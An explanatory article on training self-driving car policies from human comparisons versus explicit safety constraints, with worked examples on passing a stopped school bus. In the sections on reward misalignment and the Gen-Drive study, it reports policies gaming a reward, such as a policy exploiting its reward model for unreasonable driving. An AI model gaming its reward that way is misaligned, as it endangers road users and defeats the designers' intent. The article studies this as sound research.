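# Human Preferences and Explicit Safety Constraints in Training Self-Driving Cars

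## How a driving policy is trained, and what counts as a red line

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a self-driving car senses into a planned movement. Earlier systems split this work among separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Researchers now often train a single network to do all of it "end to end", from camera images to the car's path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews the training methods.

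Engineers can tune a driving policy on human preferences, meaning people's judgments of which drive is better. They can also hold it to explicit safety constraints, which forbid certain conduct or limit how often it happens. The choice matters most for red lines, meaning conduct that no gain in speed, comfort or style can justify, such as passing a school bus stopped with its lights flashing. Can a policy learn a red line from preferences alone, or does its training also need negative feedback and explicit constraints?

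### The stopped school bus

Suppose a car is on a two-lane road in Texas. A school bus ahead has stopped to let children off, and its red lights are flashing. The car can wait behind the bus, pass at walking pace with a wide gap, or pass at normal speed.

The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* section requires a driver approaching a stopped school bus with flashing lights to stop before reaching it and wait until the bus moves, its driver signals the car to proceed, or the lights go out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tells drivers not to try to pass because children often cross the street as they get on or off.

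Drivers were once supposed to creep past a stopped school bus. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to a 1934 section of a model traffic code, which required drivers to slow to a prudent speed of no more than 10 miles per hour. A later version required them to stop before going on, and today's laws require them to stop and remain stopped. A car that creeps past moves slowly and smoothly and touches nobody, so a person who watched a short clip of it might well call it careful driving. But the law now requires the car to wait, and a child who is not yet in the road might step out.

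### What a policy takes in and puts out

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published a dataset that shows the usual inputs and outputs of a driving policy. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that receives images from eight cameras covering the full circle around the car, a routing command (go straight, left or right), and the car's positions, speeds and accelerations over the past four seconds. The policy outputs a trajectory, which is a path with its timing, for the next five seconds. The trajectory consists of twenty points, four per second, so the spacing between them shows the car's speed. If the car waits, the points bunch up behind the bus. If it creeps, they run past the bus close together, and if it passes at normal speed, they are far apart.

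Researchers describe the learning problem in terms of states, actions, rewards and a policy. The state is the situation at one moment, which in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) consists of each vehicle's position, speed and heading. Sensors capture only part of the state, so *PerlAD* (2026) distinguishes it from the observation. A child hidden behind a bus is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera images. The action is what the policy chooses, which may be an acceleration and a steering command, as in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a path with a target speed, as in *PerlAD*, or a whole trajectory. The reward, written *r*(*s*, *a*), is a number that scores action *a* in state *s*, usually for safety, progress and comfort. The policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions.

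A good policy, on this account, is one that collects a high total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The sum runs over the time steps *t* of a drive. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over all the situations the policy may bring the car into. Because the formula adds up the rewards, a gain at one step can offset a loss at another, which is harmless for comfort and speed but a problem for red lines.

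### Copying drivers, and learning from reward

Imitation learning uses no reward. Engineers record what expert drivers did in many states and adjust the policy until its actions match theirs. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) writes this as minimising the average of a loss ℓ(π(*a* | *s*), *a*), which measures how far the policy's choice in state *s* differs from the driver's action *a*. A policy trained this way learns normal driving quickly.

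In their survey, Xu and colleagues list three weaknesses of learning from demonstrations. First, good demonstrations cost a lot to collect, and they contain mistakes. Second, small errors carry the car into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. Third, dangerous situations are rare. At Waymo, Xu and colleagues ran an automated search through 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual, difficult scenes. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept less than a third of those.

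Many human drivers pass school buses illegally. A yearly survey that Wright and colleagues cite put the number of illegal passes in the United States at over 43.5 million in the 2022–23 school year. A policy that faithfully copied ordinary drivers would copy some of those passes. Yet NHTSA found in a representative survey that most drivers know the basic rule. People's judgments of driving may therefore be better training data than their driving, which is one reason to collect those judgments.

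In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Most of this happens in simulation. In *DriveZero* (2026), for example, a teacher policy learned from scratch in simulated traffic built from real driving logs, and a camera-only policy then learned from the teacher instead of from human trajectories. Unlike copying, trial and error lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes. But Xu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can take millions of interactions, that unrestrained exploration leads to collisions and traffic offences, and that a policy trained in one city may do badly in another.

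They also describe reward misalignment, the problem that bears most directly on red lines. Driving has many aims, and a designer has to combine them into one number. Suppose the reward adds points for progress and smoothness and deducts points for collisions. Creeping past the school bus makes progress, reduces comfort only slightly and, in most runs, hits nobody. It can therefore score higher than waiting, in which case a policy that learns well will learn to creep past.

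Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the designer's number with one that a program infers from people's judgments. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of short trajectories and mark the better one in each pair.
2. A program fits a reward model, a function that gives any trajectory a numerical score, so that the trajectories people chose tend to score higher.
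3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Raters can also give scores, as in Waymo's dataset, where experts rated three trajectories for the same moment from 0 to 10. When training uses a reward model, the policy is still trained to maximise a single number. Creeping past the bus gets a score, perhaps a low one, which is weighed against other scores.

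### Three kinds of red line

Collisions that the car causes are the plainest red lines. Legal prohibitions form another kind, among them running a red light, driving the wrong way and passing the stopped bus. A third is leaving the drivable road. All three kinds appear in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, and its scoring rule shows one way of treating red lines differently from other faults. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the rule for the original version:

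$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}$$

The terms in the fraction measure ordinary qualities: time to collision (*TTC*), progress (*EP*) and comfort (*C*). The fraction is then multiplied by *NC*, which stands for "no at-fault collision", and *DAC*, "drivable-area compliance", so a trajectory that leaves the road scores 0 however fast and smooth it is. If the designers had instead put *DAC* into the average with a weight of 5, a trajectory that left the road but was perfect in all other respects would have kept 12/17 of the full score, or about 0.71.

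According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the benchmark's second version adds two multipliers for legal prohibitions, one for stop lines at red lights and one for wrong-way driving. Driving the wrong way for up to 2 metres leaves the score unchanged, between 2 and 6 metres halves it, and anything longer reduces it to zero. None of the four multipliers tests for a stopped school bus.

Even a multiplier of zero barely lowers a policy's overall score when violations are rare, because the benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the results. A policy that scores 0.9 in 999 scenes and zero in one, where it drives off the road, still averages 0.899.

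Red lines also have exceptions. NAVSIM ignores some collisions for which the car is not at fault, such as when it is standing still, and its second version waives a test wherever the human driver scored zero on the same test. Xu and colleagues at Waymo object to heavy penalties for leaving the road because a car might reasonably go partly off it to escape an emergency. Similarly, the Texas Transportation Code's *Operation and Movement of Vehicles* chapter lets a driver use an improved shoulder to avoid a collision, but only if the move is necessary and safe. The school-bus rule does not apply to a bus on a separate roadway. A usable red line therefore has to include conditions, such as forbidding a car to leave the road without need, or to pass a stopped bus on the same roadway before the law allows it. Someone has to write these conditions down or find a way for the policy to learn them.

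### Five signals and what they promise

Engineers have five main ways of telling a policy that passing the bus is wrong.

| Signal | What it is | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Preference signal | A human judgment that one trajectory is better than another | The policy leans towards drives that people rank higher; no act is off limits |
| Negative feedback | A human signal that a particular action or trajectory was wrong, such as an "unsafe" label or a takeover, in which a human driver seizes control | The policy tends to avoid conduct like the marked example; unmarked situations stay open |
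| Soft penalty | A deduction from the reward for each violation | Violations cost something; enough reward elsewhere outweighs the cost |
| Cost limit | A ceiling on the expected amount of violation, enforced on average during training | Violations stay below the ceiling on average; a single one remains possible |
| Hard constraint | A condition that every executed plan must meet, whatever its reward | No executed plan breaks the rule, provided that the car recognises the situation |

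Suppose the reward gives one point for each second saved, and a soft penalty deducts 30 points for illegally passing a stopped school bus. If the children need 20 seconds to get off, the car waits. If a wheelchair lift makes it 40 seconds, the car passes. A larger penalty raises the delay at which the car passes, but *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports that small penalties often yield unsafe policies and large ones yield policies so cautious that they do their task badly.

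A cost limit might allow one illegal pass per thousand stopped buses. A policy that illegally passes one bus in a thousand meets that limit, even if a child steps out during that pass. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formally distinguishes a cost limit from a hard constraint. A cost limit requires the expected total cost over a drive to stay below a threshold, whereas a hard constraint requires the cost at every step to stay below its threshold with probability 1. Wagner and colleagues consider a limit above zero sensible for things like battery use, where a little use is acceptable, but reject it where any violation would be catastrophic.

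A hard constraint gives the strongest guarantee but has the most demanding requirements. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a driving collision, but warns that they need accurate models and make the system somewhat overcautious. In the bus example, the constraint applies only if the car detects the flashing lights and recognizes that the bus is on the same roadway.

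### Two starting positions

One school of thought holds that good driving is hard to specify in written rules. Lin and Brown observe that a designer can easily reward a car for reaching its destination, but safety margins and the avoidance of aggressive manoeuvres are hard to encode by hand. People who compare drives can apply these standards without defining them. Xu and colleagues describe rare scenes from Waymo that include a flock of birds, for which time to collision is hard to measure, and a falling scooter, which a car should dodge even if the passengers get a jolt. No one could write a rule for every such scene. Rules for school buses are also hard to write because the law itself varies. Wright and colleagues found that the statutes of 54 US jurisdictions differ in content, consistency and clarity.

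The opposing position is that some conduct must be ruled out whatever the judges prefer. Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in safety-critical work, and they count speed and distance limits in critical zones among the constraints a car must never violate. They do not deny that a policy should also drive well in other respects, but they argue that reward should only be used to choose among policies that never violate these limits.

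Defenders of preferences and defenders of constraints disagree about the creeping car. A defender of preferences can reply that most drivers know the school-bus rule, so they will give creeping a low score and the reward model will learn the rule without anyone writing it. A defender of constraints can grant all of this and still object that a low score is only a penalty, which the benefit of avoiding a long enough wait can outweigh.

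## Learning a driving reward from human comparisons

A reward model's score for the creeping car depends on the comparisons people made and on the formula that turns their answers into numbers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues argue for comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) because people find the alternatives hard. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre on request or put a number on how good a trajectory is.

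### From answers to scores

Most of these methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for pairs of answers from a language model. For two trajectories A and B it reads:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

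Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two trajectories. If waiting behind the school bus scores 2.0 and creeping past it scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that people will prefer waiting in about 82% of comparisons. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

At the start nobody knows the scores. A program finds them by adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the answers, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

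$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(\tau_w)-r(\tau_l)\big)\right]$$

In each pair, τ<sub>w</sub> is the trajectory the person chose and τ<sub>l</sub> is the one they rejected. If waiting scores 2.0 and creeping scores 0.5, choosing waiting adds 0.20 to the loss and choosing creeping adds 1.70. An unexpected answer therefore shifts the scores much more than an expected one. If 82 out of 100 people choose waiting, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1.5. The gap measures how consistently people prefer waiting, not how serious they consider the offence, which limits the formula's usefulness for rare or extreme events.

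The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the situation changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should arrive at. A score of zero has no special meaning, so comparisons alone don't set a level below which conduct is forbidden.

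The usual way to score a driving clip is to add up the rewards for each moment. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators watch two simulated drives and choose the one with the more ethically appropriate actions. Each drive's score is the sum of the rewards for all its states and actions. Because annotators give one answer for the whole clip, the program has to infer from many such answers which moments made a drive worse.

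### Choosing what to ask

A person's choice between two driving behaviors gives little information, and almost none if the pair is badly chosen. Suppose 128 candidate reward functions are still possible. If all of them rank waiting above hitting a bus, asking about that pair eliminates none of them. Asking about a pair on which the candidates split 64 to 64 eliminates half. If people answer without error, seven questions that each split the remaining candidates evenly leave only one.

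Sadigh and colleagues apply this idea to a continuous range of candidate reward functions. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the candidates. It computes the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume from the range, asks a person to compare them, updates the distribution and repeats. The program constructs both trajectories itself instead of picking them from recordings, and it only uses trajectories that a car could physically drive. In a simulated driving task, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct the trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs and tested it with real users.

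A question that splits the candidate rewards evenly is still useless if the two trajectories look so alike that the person has to guess. Later methods therefore weigh how informative an answer would be against how confidently the person could give it.

The features in the reward function also limit what researchers can learn from any question. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a version of Driver, a small simulator that researchers use for this work. Its reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the edges of the road, speed, distance from the lane centres, distance from other cars, and alignment with the road. The simulator doesn't model traffic rules explicitly, although a designer could adapt some features to them, for instance by tying the speed feature to the limit on each type of road. None of the five features measures whether a bus's lights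 are flashing, so passing a bus produces the same features whether its lights are on or off. No choice of question could therefore make this reward function capture the school-bus rule.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a program that selects several questions at once, because computing a new one after every answer is slow and random questions repeat each other. Users were told to aim for safe and efficient driving in the Driver simulator. After 70 questions, the learned driving looked safe and sensible in the scenario tested, though this judgment was qualitative. Most users' preferences were very similar, but two seemed to differ on collision avoidance, which could mean more aggressive driving. Asking 70 questions about one scenario can't reveal an offence that happens once in thousands of drives.

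*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a method that asks for preferences during the drive. A car on a crowded simulated highway chose among five actions (shift left, shift right, slow down, speed up, do nothing) and asked for help when a tunable threshold was crossed. It performed better when it asked more questions. A second program took the place of the human expert, and the tasks differed in preferred lane, speed range, acceleration and following distance, so the experiment tested how efficiently the method learns ordinary driving preferences.

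### From scores to a policy

When reinforcement learning tunes the policy to the fitted reward model, engineers usually add a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one. For a situation *s* and a trajectory τ, the objective that Rafailov and colleagues give becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,\tau)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s)\big)$$

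The reference policy π<sub>ref</sub> is the policy before tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only for trajectories similar to the ones people compared. A policy that produces very different trajectories can get high scores for driving that nobody has judged.

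The policy that solves this problem exactly has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(\tau\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*s*) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy waits behind the bus half the time and creeps past it the other half, and the scores are again 2.0 and 0.5. The tuned policy waits 82% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 0.5. A smaller β or a wider gap between the scores makes creeping less likely, but its probability stays above zero as long as the scores are finite and the reference policy sometimes creeps.

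### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this formula also works backwards. Anyone who knows the tuned policy and the reference policy can recover the reward:

$$r(s,\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(\tau\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

*Z*(*s*) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both trajectories in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so *Z*(*s*) cancels. Putting the result into the cross-entropy loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

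$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Training raises the probability of the chosen trajectory relative to the reference policy and lowers that of the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of waiting and halved that of creeping, then with β = 1 the expression inside σ is log 4, or 1.39. The implied preference for waiting is 80%, and the loss is 0.22. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next update.

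With direct preference optimization (DPO), engineers no longer have to fit a separate reward model or run reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat the older procedure on summaries and single-turn dialogue. However, DPO changes little for hard safety constraints, because it solves the same objective as the older procedure, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

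The preferences used in this kind of training can also come from software. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds its preference samples from an automatic evaluator's scores.

### Two studies of driving style

Much of the driving research tests whether human feedback can change a policy's style. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, addressed safety first. They trained a policy in a traffic simulator with a hand-written reward that deducted 10 points for a collision and 1 point for each lane change, and added up to 1 point for good speed within the limit. A separate car-following program helped prevent collisions with the vehicle ahead.

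Wang and colleagues then collected 6,000 sets of clips of this policy changing lanes and showed them in pairs to people who favoured either a conservative or an aggressive style. The annotators chose the clip they preferred, or skipped the pair if they couldn't decide. The researchers used these choices to fit one reward model for each style. Each model sorts clips into preferred and not preferred, and the researchers used it to tune the policy further.

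The tuned policies changed lanes as the annotators wished. A distance of 40 metres to the vehicle ahead separated the aggressive and conservative styles well in the annotators' choices. Over 1,000 simulated runs per model on a road with a parked car, the aggressive policy made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres than the original policy, and the conservative policy made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. In moving traffic, the increases were 27.4% and 35.5%, respectively.

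The learned reward replaced the hand-written one, including its collision penalty. To preserve what the policy had already learned, Wang and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained only its last two layers. The annotators tended not to label clips with abnormal lane changes or potential collisions, so the most dangerous clips contributed little to the new reward. The published results show that comparisons can change driving style, in this case the distance and timing of lane changes. They don't include the collision rate after tuning, so it is unclear whether the earlier safety training survived.

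*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a system intended to match a driving policy to different human styles. The researchers worked with recorded driving from the carmaker Li Auto and tested the system on an aggressive style. They used records of takeovers to find scenes where style matters, such as overtaking through the opposite lane, and gathered 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.

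TrajHF gives a trajectory a higher reward the closer it is to the path that the aggressive human driver took, instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. The policy generates eight trajectories for each scene, and training makes those with rewards above the average of the eight more likely. An additional term rewards the policy for keeping some of its earlier behavior.

Human comparisons were used in the evaluation. Five professional annotators looked at 199 clips in which the untuned policy had clearly missed the desired style. They picked the trajectory that better fitted the style, or called a tie, without knowing which policy had produced which trajectory. They rated the TrajHF policy better than or equal to the untuned one in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary supervised training on the same clips.

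One published example shows vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle ahead, with another vehicle coming the other way. The policy mostly stays behind the road users before tuning, but plans to pass them in the opposite lane afterward. An annotator asked only which trajectory looks more aggressive should choose the pass, whether or not it is legal. Li and colleagues measured style, distance from the human path and the diversity of the proposals on these clips, but not how often the more aggressive policy broke a traffic law or came too close to someone.

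They did measure collisions and departures from the road on NAVSIM, where their trajectory generator scored 94.0 out of 100 overall, 99.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 97.5 for staying in the drivable area, which means its plan left that area in about one scene in forty. For this test, the system chose each plan from 100 candidates, and its pre-training did not use the Li Auto recordings. The result is stronger evidence for the generator and its selection step than for the tuning towards an aggressive style.

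Racing games make it easier to study driving style separately from safety. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) fits reward models for fast, aggressive and timid driving in *Gran Turismo 7*. For the fast style, the preferred trajectory is the one with the shorter lap time, so no explicit safety constraint affects the comparison.

### A vision-language model as the judge

Human comparisons are expensive, so *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of the human labour with GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and text. The system generates several possible futures for a traffic scene, including the movements of other road users, and uses a reward model to select the best.

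To train that reward model, they took 5,000 scenes and generated 32 varied plans for each. They compared 50 pairs of plans per scene, or 250,000 pairs in all. A program first settled the obvious cases by checking each pair for collisions and departures from the road, and GPT-4o judged the rest. They gave GPT-4o a front-camera picture, a bird's-eye view of both plans, and the plans' coordinates. They told it to consider surrounding objects and traffic rules, then choose the better plan or declare them equal. Finally, they trained the reward model on all the pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss.

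The two gravest faults that the labelling covers thus come from explicit rules, and the model's taste decides only where those rules don't.

Huang and colleagues tested the policies on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic in simulation while the policy drives. Higher scores are better in every column, including collisions. PDM is a rule-based scoring formula they used for comparison, and PDM-Closed is a planner that uses rules to generate and select its plans.

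| Planner | Overall | Collision score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, one plan | 0.826 | 0.916 | 0.844 |
| Tuned on the learned reward, one plan | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.901 |
| Tuned on the PDM score, one plan | 0.855 | 0.946 | 0.866 |
| Tuned on the learned reward, best of several plans | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.899 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.912 | 0.970 | 0.927 |

Learning from preferences improved both safety and progress. But when each policy made a single plan, tuning on the learned reward gave clearly more progress and slightly more collisions than tuning on the rule-based score. The fully rule-based planner did best on all three measures, although Huang and colleagues caution that its designers optimised it for nuPlan's metrics and that it may adapt less well to real roads.

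The overall score peaked at 0.875 after 1,000 tuning steps and fell to 0.812 after 2,000, while the collision score fell from 0.957 to 0.921. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy may have begun to exploit the reward model, earning high scores for unreasonable driving. To prevent this, they stopped tuning at 1,000 steps. The study counts collisions only as part of an average over many scenes, and it reports no separate figures for offences such as passing a stopped bus.

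### Trajectories with human ratings

Waymo's end-to-end dataset collects ratings rather than just choices, and its grading scheme sets a penalty for illegal acts. Xu and colleagues generated up to 64 trajectories for each critical moment and narrowed them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters picked three of these, at least one of which had to be appropriate, and graded them using camera images, a map and the later movements of other road users.

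Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. If a trajectory has several faults, they may deduct more at their discretion. A trajectory needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

Under this scheme, a trajectory that creeps past the school bus scores 8 points if its only fault is that it is illegal. A trajectory that lawfully waits, but brakes once unnecessarily and hesitates too long, also scores 8. A rater who also considers the pass unsafe takes off another 2 points, which leaves 6, or less if the rater uses the discretionary deduction. The raters may well think that passing a school bus is far worse than hesitating, but the deduction for it is small because of the scale they use.

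To evaluate a policy, Xu and colleagues compare its trajectory with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. If it is within a set distance of a rated trajectory, it receives that trajectory's score. Beyond that distance, the score decays. The policy's score for the scene is the best of the three results, with a minimum of 4. The rater feedback score is the average over all scenes.

The tolerance is generous for a strict safety limit. For a car that starts at less than 1.4 metres per second, the allowed deviation along the road is 2 metres after three seconds and 3.6 metres after five. A car that should stay stopped behind the bus could roll forward at 0.6 metres per second, covering 3 metres in five seconds, and still earn the full 10 points. If it drove past at normal speed, it could get the minimum of 4, the same score it would get for turning right where every rated trajectory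 turns left.

Several teams have trained on Waymo's ratings. One system, Poutine, used the rater feedback score as its reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.986 on the public leaderboard. AutoVLA, whose reward measured distance from the recorded car's path, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when its reward matches the final test, though the two systems also used different training data. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists published scores on the hidden test set, including 7.84 for SimWAM and 7.856 for FROST-Drive. Each score is a mean over eleven scene categories, such as construction sites, cyclists and special vehicles. No category isolates illegal acts, so two policies with the same score could differ widely in how often they commit them.

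Researchers increasingly train models to do the rating. *DriveReward* (2026) introduces a dataset and a vision-language reward model whose scores include a separate one for legality. Adding its scores to a rule-based reward improved safety across several driving policies but slightly reduced efficiency. These results, too, are benchmark averages. A separate legality score at least lets engineers see when a policy gains comfort or speed by breaking the law, which a single overall preference hides.

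*DriveJudge* (2026) tests such a rater against 862 pairs of trajectories from an earlier dataset, DriveCritic. GPT-4 marked the better trajectory in each pair, humans verified its choices, and the researchers removed pairs without a clear preference. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater gives the preferred trajectory the higher score. Every pair counts equally, so errors on a few serious offences would barely lower the accuracy, just as rare violations barely lower a NAVSIM average.

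## When comparisons capture a red line, and when they miss it

Comparisons can teach a policy a red line if everyone who judges the clips treats it as one, even though average scores hide rare offences. Lin and Brown prove this for judges who want different things from a policy and agree only about safety. In their model, each judge scores a trajectory by adding two rewards. The personal reward varies between judges, since one may like speed and another a smooth ride. The shared reward is zero at a safe step and −*K* at an unsafe one, with the same *K* for every judge.

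### When all the judges agree

Suppose a clip has *L* steps and no personal reward is larger than *R* in either direction. An unsafe clip does best if it earns *R* at every step and breaks the rule only once, which gives *LR* − *K*. A safe clip does worst if it earns −*R* at every step, which gives −*LR*. Every judge therefore prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one if

$$-LR > LR-K,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad K>2LR$$

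With 40 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, an unsafe clip scores at most 40 − *K* and a safe clip at least −40, so *K* must exceed 80 for every safe clip to outscore every unsafe one. A judge with a *K* of 81 prefers the most tedious lawful wait behind the school bus to the most enjoyable illegal pass. With a *K* of 50, the enjoyable pass could score −10 and beat the tedious wait, which could score −40.

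Lin and Brown show that a single reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons from such a crowd, also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one. They rely on an earlier result that the fitted scores rank trajectories by Borda count, the average share of comparisons a trajectory wins against all the others. If all the judges prefer waiting to creeping, then waiting beats everything that creeping beats, as well as creeping itself, so it has a higher share of wins and a higher score.

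This is the best case for preferences, because the judges can disagree about everything except safety. But the proof assumes that all judges draw the line in the same place and never make mistakes, and that the data are unlimited. It also gives only a ranking, so it shows that waiting scores higher than creeping but not by how much.

### Weights and majorities

The unknown amount matters once engineers add the fitted reward to another one, for instance a reward for finishing a new route quickly. Lin and Brown write the combination with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

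$$r'(s,a)=(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}}(s,a)+\omega\,\hat r(s,a)$$

Here *r̂* is the fitted reward. Suppose it puts waiting 3 points above creeping, while the new reward gives creeping 5 points for the time it saves. If ω is 0.5, creeping scores 2.5 and waiting scores 1.5. If ω is 0.7, creeping scores 1.5 and waiting scores 2.1. The car switches from creeping to waiting at the bus when ω passes 0.625, but the engineer can't learn this threshold from the comparisons. In Lin and Brown's experiments, a weight of 0.1 gave good task performance but many violations. A weight of 0.9 kept the policy safe, but the policy did well only on tasks that suited the majority of the judges.

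The majority has this influence because the fitted reward absorbs personal tastes along with the shared rule. Lin and Brown prove that one group of judges fixes the whole ranking if its share of the comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{n-1}{n+N}$$

where *n* is the number of trajectories and *N* is the smallest number that the group places between any two trajectories on which the crowd disagrees. This threshold is higher than it looks. If the crowd disagrees about any pair at all, it must also disagree about some pair that the group ranks next to each other, so *N* is zero. With 100 trajectories, the group would need more than 99% of the data.

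Partial dominance begins much sooner. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the fitted reward still ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it overrated the trajectories that this group liked. The red line survived because every group shared it. If most judges think that passing a school bus at walking pace is fine, their view can dominate the reward just as a preference for speed can.

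### Composing skills instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown's remedy is to leave the fitted reward out of the new task altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. A program takes a set of comparisons from one judge and infers a short numerical code for what that judge wants.
2. For each code, it trains a skill, meaning a policy that behaves as such a judge would like.
3. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step. It learns from the new task's reward alone.

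A self-driving car might have one skill that drives briskly, another that drives gently, and a third that keeps to the left lane. If every skill waits behind a stopped school bus, no sequence of them passes it. Lin and Brown prove this for perfectly trained skills, provided that a safe way to continue exists. That condition could fail on a road if the car switches from the brisk skill when it is already too close to the bus for any other skill to stop.

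For imperfect skills, they prove that if each skill falls short of the best possible score by at most δ, and a trip uses at most *m* skills, the expected number of violations per trip is at most *m*δ/*K*. With five skills, a shortfall of 4 points and a *K* of 80, that limit is an average of one violation every four trips. The actual number may be far lower, but the guarantee depends on how well the skills are trained.

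They tested the method on six simulated tasks. The averages below are scaled so that a task reward of 1 matches that of a method with access to the true safety signal, and a violation score of 1 matches that of a policy trained only on the task reward.

| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and fitted reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
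| Composed skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward and a reward fitted to comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In three of the six tasks, a ball had to reach a target, run at a set speed or move in a circle. In the other three, a simulated ant, swimmer or cheetah had to move without exceeding a speed limit. None of the tasks involved driving, and a program, rather than people, produced the labels from known rewards.

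The experiments also fall outside the theorem, which requires a larger penalty *K* than they used. Lin and Brown set *K* to 10 because a larger penalty made the policies explore too little. The theorem requires more than 32 in the target task, where clips had 16 steps and the personal reward went up to 1, and more than 128 in the running task, with 64 steps. The low violation counts therefore show that the method can work on problems of this kind without the guarantee.

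The target task resembles traffic most, because six hazards appeared in new places each time. There, 17% and 7% of the violations remained under the two versions of the method, compared with 4% under the true safety signal. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety suffered while task performance hardly changed. When the simulated judges labelled different clips instead of all labelling the same ones, one version's average violations rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Both problems are likely with human judges, who make mistakes and, in a large crowd, are unlikely to watch the same clips.

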